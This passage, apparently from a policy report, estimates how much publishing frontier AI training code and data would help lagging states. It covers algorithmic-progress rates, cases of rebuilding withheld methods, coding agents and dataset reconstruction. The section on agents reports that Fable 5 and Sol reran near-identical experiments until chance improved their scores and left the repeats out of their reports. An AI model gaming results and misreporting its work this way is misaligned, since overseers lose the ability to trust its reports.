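The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. This is closer to what a state that is behind wants to know. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with Artificial Analysis' test scores, and fits a line through the models that reached each score with less computation than any earlier model. It estimates that the computation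 needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025, including the effect of improvements in post-training.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that most of this result comes from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of computation to compensate for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. This is a good reason not to use 60 as the general rate of progress. But developers with many chips and inefficient methods gain the most from somebody else's training code.

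| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Source of the estimate | Months saved if m = 1.5 | Months saved if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012–2023 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 3 | The 2024 estimate for 2012–2023, rounded | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient therefore saves about 4.4 months at the older rate and 2.7 at the newer one.

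Evidence from the leading developers favours the higher rates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithmic progress, but this is a guess.

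Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If Anthropic's training runs grew that quickly, its methods must have improved more than fourfold a year to contribute the larger share. That fits a g of six better than a g of three, although Anthropic's runs may have grown more slowly than the average.

Efficiency may also have improved faster during 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, so this doesn't show that efficiency is improving seven times faster. Measured improvement in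 what the models can do has not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later stages of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A state that had copied only Anthropic's pretraining methods would have missed most of that improvement.

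### What makes the saving smaller or larger

The release cannot save a state more time than the state would have needed to find the method on its own. Suppose its engineers would have found a method with m = 1.5 in two months. The formula gives 4.4 months at g = 3 and 2.7 months at g = 6, but the state would have had the same effective compute after two months without the release. The saving is therefore two months at either rate. A state that would have needed a year saves the full 4.4 or 2.7 months.

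This limit matters most for the biggest advances, because other laboratories rush to copy them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. Under the formula, a tenfold gain saves 25 months if g is 3, or 15 months if g is 6. But DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months, so OpenAI's code could have saved DeepSeek about four months at most. Once R1 was out, less capable laboratories could read DeepSeek's paper.

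The right value of g is the rate at which the particular state would improve its methods without the release. A laboratory with strong staff who read everything published may keep pace with the field. One that improves its methods only twofold a year would gain seven months from a method with m = 1.5, unless it would have found the method itself within that time. A release is therefore likely to save the most time for the states in the middle of the previous section's table and for the less experienced buyers of chips inside China.

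The formula also assumes that the state's chips stay the same. If a state expands its computing power fourfold a year while its methods improve threefold, its effective compute rises about twelvefold. A method with m = 1.5 saves that state only about two months, because new chips would soon have provided the same gain. Export controls keep some states' chip supply closer to fixed, so a published method saves those states more time.

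A complete training recipe contains many methods, and their gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues undid the improvements in a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Multiplying the separate factors gave an expected increase of 21.7 times, but undoing all the improvements together increased the computation needed by only 7.9 times. In the earlier example, three methods with m = 1.5 gave a combined factor of almost 3.4. If those methods overlapped as much as the improvements in this experiment, the factor would be about 2.3, and at g = 3 they would save about nine months instead of thirteen.

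Most of the individual changes also reduced the computing power needed by a factor of less than 1.5, though a handful came close to a factor of two or exceeded it. So 1.5 is a high estimate for a single published technique, but it may be low for everything in a leading developer's code.

These measurements count arithmetic operations, so they leave out some of what training code provides. The program Flash Attention, for example, performs the same calculation in less time and with less energy. Other changes hardly reduce the operation count but make a training run less likely to fail. Programs that keep processors busy can double a state's useful computation, as in the earlier example. That doubling would be worth 7.6 months of progress at a rate of threefold a year, or 4.6 months at sixfold.

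### Methods that work better at large scale

So far m has been the same for a university and for a government with a huge data centre. Gundlach and colleagues found that for the most important advances, it varies with computing power. They define the gain as a function of computing power, f(C). If the old method uses an amount of computation C, the new one matches it with C divided by f(C). Everyone saves the same proportion if f(C) is constant, but those with more computing power save a larger proportion if it rises with C.

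The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient over the period, but the changes tested on a small model gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

Researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the size of training runs in 2017 gave a factor of about 77. The other large gain came from Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data, which DeepMind published in 2022. It also saves more computation in larger runs.

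At the scale of 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The two changes that work better at scale made up 88% of it, measured in logarithms so that each doubling counts equally. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

The experiments were small, so the exact figures are less reliable. The largest models had 29 million parameters, while K2 Horizon's largest has 375 billion. The factor of 3,360 comes from extending the curves far beyond the data, and a slightly different slope would change it considerably. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because the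 transformer's advantage was already growing within the range tested.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. At g = 3, the published design would save about one month for someone limited to the smaller run and fifteen months for someone able to do the larger one. China's best-equipped laboratories would therefore gain more from such a method than Switzerland, as long as neither already had it.

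A state with few chips is also less likely to find such a method itself, because the method may look useless in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A state that can test only small models would probably reject them. If a developer publishes its recipe with results from a large run, the state learns which methods to keep, even though it lacks the chips to test them at that scale itself. The method may bring only a modest gain at the state's scale, but without publication the state could wait a long time to get it.

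Past progress is a poor guide to what a new release adds. Every state already has the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so neither is part of what newly published code would add. Measured progress can also be rapid or zero depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built in the same way. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. A state that already trains mixture-of-experts models would learn nothing from the design, however much more efficient it is than an LSTM.

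The measured value of g also depends on scale. Davidson thinks companies probably estimate their yearly progress by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. If the new model is also larger, some of the measured gain comes from its size. In Davidson's example, a company that triples its training compute measures a gain of about 3x, but the new methods would give only 2.5x at the old scale. Davidson expects this distortion to be small. The lower figure is the right one for a state that cannot get more chips, and using it raises the value of a method with m = 1.5 from 4.4 to 5.3 months.

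### When both sides have the method

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that shared methods help a competitor with less compute catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The article argues that if both sides benefit equally from the same method, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. A method can close the gap only if it gives the side with less compute a larger benefit.

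The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on who had the method before publication. In the table, the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower, and the method has m = 1.5. In the last two rows, the method works less well at the follower's scale, so the follower's factor is only 1.2.

| Who had the method before | Gap in effective compute before | Gap after publication |
|---|---|---|
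| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Only the leader | 15 | 10 |
| Only the follower | 6.7 | 10 |
| Neither, and it favours large scale | 10 | 12.5 |
| Only the leader, and it favours large scale | 15 | 12.5 |

Epoch AI's argument applies to the first row. It fits a university's discovery, or a small company's technique that every large laboratory can adopt immediately. When DeepSeek publishes a method, the American laboratories can use it too, and the gap may even grow. But a leading developer that publishes its own training code gains nothing from the release, because it already uses that code, while a follower that lacks the methods gains a great deal.

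Anthropic appears to think it has methods of this kind. Sam McCandlish believes the company probably trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on a Chinese technology site. He had no access to the competitors' training data, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, publishing Anthropic's code would help OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese laboratories.

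The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put the best American laboratories about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the calculation. If a lead grows with the logarithm of effective compute, publishing one private method with m = 1.5 would shorten the 13-month lead by about two months. Publishing a whole recipe four times as efficient as the follower's would shorten it by six and a half months, about as much as the institute attributes to distillation. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether a factor of four is realistic, and the follower might have found some of the methods sooner.

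Epoch AI has other reasons for doubting that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that understood a method on the day of its release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would improve further in that time. Laboratories also use most of their compute for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying worked very well, they could have skipped more of them.

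That evidence concerns how know-how spreads now, through channels such as gossip, job changes and attempts to reconstruct a method from public hints. Complete working code would probably spare a follower many more experiments, especially if the developer also published the results of its failed runs. The three-month delay applies with or without publication, because a state that found the method itself would also have to train a model with it.

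The size of the gap matters most to a government that fears losing a race. For other dangers, what a state's model can do matters more than its rank. A model that can write working cyberattacks is dangerous even if another country has a better one. If a published method lets a state build such a model four months sooner, that danger arrives four months sooner, even if the leader has moved ahead by the same amount.

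backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, applies this point to Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations. Some proposals for international agreements would let developers publish their methods, because inspectors would watch every data centre large enough to use them. If frontier models need so little computation, backslashN argues, data centres that nobody monitors may soon be large enough. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and that the most capable ones may have used more.

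A rough calculation supports the concern. Pretraining K2 Horizon's largest model would take about 2,000 H100s one month, and a run of 10²⁶ operations is about fifty times larger. Humain's planned site in Saudi Arabia, with the equivalent of roughly 40,000 H100s, could finish such a run in about two and a half months. But the resulting model would be as good as Anthropic's only if Humain had equally efficient methods and comparable data. With methods a quarter as efficient, Humain would need almost ten months to train an equally good model, not counting the experiments beforehand.

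## How long funded teams take to rebuild withheld code

Developers have often announced a result while keeping the code private, and other teams have then tried to reproduce it. The dates of these attempts give a rough idea of how long a state would take to rebuild withheld code, which nobody can measure in a controlled experiment.

### What happened after developers held code back

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper and released its smallest version. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. Six months later, two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of that size. They collected a substitute dataset, adapted the published code of a similar model called Grover, and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. Their model scored about as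 well as OpenAI's on standard language tests. In the same month Nvidia announced a model of the GPT-2 type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest, trained on 512 processors.

Other teams took longer to match GPT-3. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 without weights or training code, and Meta released a comparable model, OPT-175B, two years later. But Meta's main training run began only in late 2021 and took about two months on 992 A100s, so most of the delay came before it started. Huawei had announced a model with more parameters than GPT-3 eleven months after the paper, though trained on far less text. The delay can therefore reflect how much other teams want a copy as well as how hard it is to make one.

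DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which predict the shapes of proteins, provide two cleaner cases. In July 2021 DeepMind published the weights and inference code of AlphaFold 2 but not its training code. In June 2022 an academic team led from Columbia University released OpenFold, a version that others could train. DeepMind released less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules such as drugs. Its May 2024 paper came with detailed pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of a program in plain language) and a web service with a daily limit, but no code. By September Chai Discovery, an American start-up, had released a model that it had trained for about a month on 128 A100s. Chai Discovery reported that its model scored 77% on a test of fitting drug-like molecules to proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Conditions were unusually good for copying because most of the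 training data came from a public archive of protein structures.

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. In September 2024 it announced that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It did not disclose the method, and users could not see the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of training R1 from its V3 model at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3 itself. It had published its reinforcement learning method months before o1 appeared, so it was probably already working on the problem.

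| What the developer announced | What outsiders had | Who rebuilt it | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, smallest model | Two students | 6 months | Similar scores |
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Paper, weights, inference code | Academic team | 11 months | Similar accuracy |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper with pseudocode, web service | Chai Discovery | 4 months | 77% against 76% |
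| o1, September 2024 | Announcement, use of the model | DeepSeek | 4 months | 79.8% against 79.2% |
| R1, January 2025 | Paper, weights | ByteDance and Tsinghua University | 2 months | 50% against 47%, on a smaller model and in mathematics only |

These cases probably make rebuilding look easier than it is, because failed attempts usually go unreported and outsiders cannot time the rebuilding of a method they don't know exists. All the teams in the table were also highly skilled. For a strong team with enough computing power that knows a method exists, two to six months seems a fair estimate. A less experienced national laboratory might need a year, as the OpenFold team did, or might fail.

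### Eight weeks with R1 but no training code

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a long paper, but not the training code or data. That makes R1 the best test of how much missing training code slows a team that already has the weights.

A team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the method published in DeepSeek's R1 paper to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had scored 47% on the 2024 AIME with the same method and model, but the team's first attempt scored 30%. In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025), the team suggests that the R1 paper may have left out critical details and notes that other groups had similar trouble.

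The method works by comparing a model's answers with one another. In the team's version, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a program gives an answer +1 if the final number is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training code then calculates:

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The code makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, by amounts that depend on the advantage.

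The team added five changes one after another.

| Change | Problem it dealt with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain method) | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Good reasoning lost points just for being long | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens become likely faster | The model's answers became nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalise length gradually | A sudden penalty at the limit gave misleading signals | 41 |
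| Count every token equally | Tokens in long answers had too little influence | 42 |
| Replace problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | These problems taught the model nothing | 50 |

The second change was a small fix to one setting. To keep training stable, the code limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The model therefore keeps strengthening what it already does and stops trying alternatives. The team raised the upper limit to 28% but left the lower one at 20%, because loosening it would have pushed unlikely tokens down to zero.

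The last change drops problems on which the model's 16 answers are all right or all wrong. In either case each score equals the average, so the formula sets each advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. All-right problems become more common as the model improves, so the team's code keeps drawing new problems until it has a full batch of 512 with both right and wrong answers. That adds work to each step, but training took no longer overall because it needed fewer steps. The finished system passed DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps.

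The 8-point gain in the last row was measured after the other changes had been made, and adding the changes in a different order might have altered the gain from each. Some of the original 17-point gap may also have come from DeepSeek's data rather than its code. The team prepared its own 17,000 problems, rewriting them where necessary so that every answer was a whole number that a program could check.

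DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and *DAPO* is dated 17 March, eight weeks later. Even with DeepSeek's code and data, the DAPO team would have had to adapt the programs to its own machines and repeat the run, which might have taken two to four weeks. By this rough estimate, the code and data would have saved four to six weeks. The estimate applies to a very strong team with more than 30 contributors, which built on verl, a public framework for reinforcement learning that ByteDance engineers had helped to write. A team without that experience might have stayed at 30% for much longer, or blamed the base model and given up.

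The team then published its own training code and data, so any later group could start from a score of 50%. DeepSeek's decision to withhold its code had delayed even the least capable groups by only eight weeks, because one strong group rebuilt the method and published it. The delay is much longer when the groups that succeed don't publish. That happened with reinforcement learning on large mixture-of-experts models such as R1, for which Lambert still found no open recipe more than a year after R1's release. A state with a first-rate laboratory can rebuild such a recipe in private, but other states have to wait until somebody publishes it.

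### Strong laboratories that use public code

Strong teams use a great deal of published code, which suggests that they could not easily write all of it themselves.

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Most optimizers scale the change to each weight separately, but Muon evens out the changes across a whole table of weights so that a few dominant patterns do not outweigh the rest. It came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, dates Muon to October 2024 and notes that it cut the record training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

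Four months later, Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that Muon could train much larger models with about half the computation the standard optimizer needed. Moonshot had to add a way to keep the weights from growing too large and adjust how much each training step changed different parts of the network. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon, after adding another fix for numbers that grew out of control at that scale. METR (2026) notes that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 also used Muon.

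Moonshot therefore had the skill to improve Muon considerably but had not invented it. It still had to do the work of scaling up, but the published code saved it from searching for the idea and for details that are tedious to find by trial and error, such as the three constants in the short formula that Muon applies repeatedly to each table of changes. If Moonshot would have needed a year to find something as good, the months-saved formula puts the value of a halving at nearly five months at the faster rate of progress.

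The speedrun also shows how much people gain from existing material. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement over 77 records. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from, and attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques imported from papers or libraries, 3.0 to adapted techniques, and only 1.6 to ideas the contributors invented. One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. Many early records simply brought an old program up to date, and a state with ageing training code would start from a similar position. But the contest uses a model with 124 million parameters, and METR warns that tricks found at that size may not help at a thousand times the scale.

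Nvidia's Megatron software, which spreads the training of one model over many processors, has had a wider effect on Chinese laboratories. Nvidia first published it in 2019, with its 8.3-billion-parameter model. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance built its own system on top of Megatron and used it to train a model on 12,288 processors. ByteDance's system kept the processors usefully busy 55.2% of the time, 1.34 times the figure for Megatron, which implies about 41% for the public version. So even one of China's richest technology companies preferred to start from public code, although it could improve that code by a third. Huawei maintains software that helps Megatron run on Huawei's chips, so laboratories that cannot buy Nvidia processors can still use some of Nvidia's work.

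DeepSeek wrote its training system from scratch to suit its own machines. Public code is therefore a convenience for the best teams, but it may allow a slightly less capable team to do its first large run this year instead of next.

### What code leaves out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), makes the best-known case that written information is not enough to reproduce a difficult technology. It draws on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers at American laboratories. The designers said that computer programs could not replace judgement, which people acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped training successors, the skill could die out, and a country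 that wanted weapons again would have to reinvent much of it, even if it still had the documents.

Historically, copying the atomic bomb was slow. The United States took about three years to build its first bomb. The Soviet Union took four, although spies had given it a detailed description of the American design, and Britain took more than five, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material.

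The argument only partly applies to training runs. A computer can execute published code directly, so the code captures many skills that a drawing of a machine part does not. Researchers can also test an idea on a small model overnight, while weapons designers could test rarely and eventually not at all. DeepSeek took a few months to match o1, whereas those who copied the bomb took longer than its inventors. Tacit knowledge about AI seems easier to recreate than tacit knowledge about nuclear weapons, at least for people who already have a lot of it.

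Tacit knowledge still matters in large runs, where mistakes are expensive and small tests can mislead. Meta's engineers published a logbook for OPT-175B that records at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Each time, someone had to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier checkpoint or change a setting. In reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues found that small changes in data or settings could lead to large differences in results, and that a model's score on its training problems was often a poor guide to its score on new ones. They therefore tracked other measures, including the length and variety of the answers, and described what healthy values looked like. Advice of this kind puts into writing some tacit knowledge that code alone does not contain.

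Developers acquire such knowledge through experiments that take a lot of computation. Lambert cites Ai2's account of developing Olmo 3 and a study by Epoch AI to estimate that about 80% of the computation behind a leading model goes into research and development rather than the final run. If this rough estimate is right, a laboratory whose final run takes one month on its whole cluster will have used the equivalent of four more months on experiments. Published code that made half of those experiments unnecessary would save two months of cluster time. Lambert argues that Chinese laboratories already save one another computation by publishing detailed reports, because a laboratory doesn't have to test an idea as thoroughly once a competitor has shown that it works.

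### Whether coding agents make a description as good as code

AI agents can now write and test programs for days without help. If an agent could turn any paper into working training code, withholding the code while publishing the paper would achieve very little.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using models from early 2025. They gave agents the code for one record in the nanoGPT speedrun and asked them to reproduce the next. Some agents also received a hint, written as pseudocode, a prose description or a short imitation of a research paper. A score of 100% meant the agent had gained as much speed as the human record-holder.

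Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered more when the description was closer to code: 40% to 43% with pseudocode, 16% to 26% with prose alone, and 12% to 25% with the short paper alone. The best result, 46%, came from all three hints together. DeepSeek's R1, however, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it introduced errors while attempting complicated changes. When o3-mini had to build each record on its own previous attempt, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. A team that rebuilds a long training recipe from descriptions would face the same problem of accumulating errors.

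Agents have since become much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human version needed 2,600. They knew that a better method existed but had no internet access. Over almost nine days on eight processors, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap without being given a description of the human solution. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52%, so even a state that cannot buy access to American models has a capable assistant. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Their successful changes resembled published ones, which they may have learned about in training.

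In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested AI agents against a recent training technique that the agents could not have read about, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 processor-hours each to invent something that worked as well. Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

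The results from agents that knew the answer are more relevant to withheld code. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised details of the paper. Astra rebuilt part of the technique and got the highest score of any model, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original researchers' score. Someone with the researchers' code would have had a working version from the start, so for this technique, code was still more useful to an agent than a description in late 2026. One technique is weak evidence, though, and stronger models have come out since.

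The agents also made their results look better than they were. Both Fable 5 and Sol repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports barely mentioned the repeats or left them out. An experienced researcher would catch this, but a ministry that bought agents because it lacked such researchers might miss it.

Other studies differ on where agents fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. A published paper already answers its research question and leaves the engineering to be done, so this result suggests that agents could often reproduce the work without the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more mixed results. By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks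 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching one, and launching runs is a large part of reproducing someone else's method.

A state would normally use agents to help its engineers rather than replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial in which people tried to speed up a fine-tuning program. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, so the better assistant alone made them about 1.8 times as fast.

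Better agents speed up both adapting published code and rebuilding withheld code. Suppose a team needs eight weeks to rebuild a method and three to adapt the original code, so having the code saves five weeks. If agents make both jobs 1.8 times as fast, the saving shrinks to about 2.8 weeks. It would shrink less if agents sped up rebuilding less than adapting, which seems likely when nobody has explained the method. Agents are also most useful to teams that can check the agents' work. Those teams needed published code least, and its value is probably falling fastest for them.

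### Hiring and theft

A state can also get know-how by hiring people. Early in 2025 ByteDance hired Yonghui Wu, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, to lead basic research at its AI laboratory. *DAPO* lists Wu among its supervisors. A new employee cannot legally bring a former employer's code or secrets, but brings years of experience of what usually works. Published code leaves out that experience, and a government with enough money can hire several people who have it.

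Withheld material is sometimes transferred illegally. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The case shows that withheld material can leave a well-defended company, but it doesn't show that any laboratory used the material to train a better model. Many of the files concerned Google's own hardware, which a Chinese company could not buy.

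Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that leaks through people were highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability. Withholding code is therefore less effective against a state with a good intelligence service than the rebuilding times suggest. But theft and recruitment are slow and uncertain, and a state usually has to choose one target at a time. Only a few states can do either on a large scale, but any state can download published code the day it appears.

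## Training data: general text, purchased data and dangerous datasets

A team with working training code, whether downloaded, rebuilt or stolen, still needs data to run it on, and some data is much harder to replace than other data. Anyone can collect text and images from the web. Companies sell tasks and feedback written by experts, and a good model can imitate much of that material. Data about dangerous pathogens or attacks on software is scarcer, and even a small amount might matter.

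### Rebuilding collections of text and images

OpenAI did not release WebText, the 40 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-2, but it explained that it had collected web pages linked from posts on the forum Reddit with at least three upvotes. Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students who copied GPT-2, used the same method to collect 38 gigabytes, which they published as OpenWebText. By July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Facebook researchers had used OpenWebText to help train a language model called RoBERTa.

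Other groups recreated Llama's training data in less than two months. Meta's paper of February 2023 listed seven sources and the share of the text that came from each. The start-up Together and several university groups followed the list to build RedPajama, which they published in April. It has 1.2 trillion tokens, while Meta had used up to 1.4 trillion. Two teams then trained models with seven billion parameters on it. Together's model scored a few points below Meta's model of that size, but OpenLLaMA, from Berkeley, roughly matched it. Both teams used the same text, so the difference in scores probably came from how they trained.

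In the third case, published weights helped outsiders replace withheld training data. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learns which captions go with which pictures. OpenAI published weights but withheld the 400 million image-caption pairs used for training. Seven months later LAION, a volunteer group, released a collection of the same size. LAION took its pairs from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and used CLIP to discard those whose captions did not fit the images.

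All these teams worked from a description, or in LAION's case from the model itself. Withers pointed out in 2024 that competitors could approximate GPT-3's mix of text because OpenAI had described its sources, and that the leading laboratories had since stopped giving such details. Nobody could rebuild the data behind Claude or GPT-6 in the same way today. However, a state can download RedPajama, its larger successors or the 21.6 terabytes that came with K2 Horizon, and it doesn't need an exact copy of anyone's web text.

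Fresh text is getting harder to collect, at least for developers who respect website owners' wishes. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that in about a year, owners had barred AI crawlers from more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. A government that ignores these restrictions loses little, and older copies of many of the pages still circulate.

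### Choosing what to keep

If everyone can get the raw text, the advantage lies in choosing the right part of it. OpenAI's CLIP allows an unusually clean test of this, because several groups trained a model of the same design on different selections of the same size. In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Xu and colleagues at Meta tried to reconstruct OpenAI's selection method. They listed 500,000 words and phrases, mostly from Wikipedia and a dictionary database, and kept the image-caption pairs whose captions contained at least one of them. To stop common subjects from crowding out rare ones, they then limited each entry to about 20,000 pairs. This reduced 1.6 billion matching pairs to 400 million, which they called MetaCLIP.

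The table shows how often each model correctly sorted photographs into 1,000 categories without any training on that task.

| Training data | Image-caption pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's collection | 400 million | 67.0% |
| OpenAI's original | 400 million | 68.3% |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| Larger MetaCLIP, same amount of training | 1 billion | 72.4% |

MetaCLIP and LAION both drew on Common Crawl, but models trained on MetaCLIP's selection scored almost four points higher. Using two and a half times as many pairs added only another 1.6 points. If OpenAI had published its original pairs in 2023, Meta would have gained a slightly worse dataset than the one it could make itself. But nobody published a selection method this good until almost three years after OpenAI announced CLIP, so OpenAI's selection program might have been very useful to outsiders in 2021.

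*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found something similar for text. It began as a contest in which everyone got the same 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and the same training code, and could choose only which text to keep. The most effective step was to use a small program to score each page by how much it resembled good answers to questions, then keep roughly the top tenth. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens chosen this way scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It beat MAP-Neo, the previous best model with open data, by 6.6 points and took 40% less computation to train. Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but Meta used 6.6 times as much computation to train it as the DataComp-LM model needed.

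The comparison with Llama 3 overstates the method's savings, because Meta trained its small model for longer than was efficient to make it cheap to run. MAP-Neo is a fairer comparison. Matching it with 40% less computation would mean that each processor did the work of 1.67 processors. Under the months-saved formula, that saves about 5.6 months if methods improve threefold a year, or 3.4 months if they improve sixfold. The new model also scored higher than MAP-Neo, so these figures are too low, though the two models also differed in other ways.

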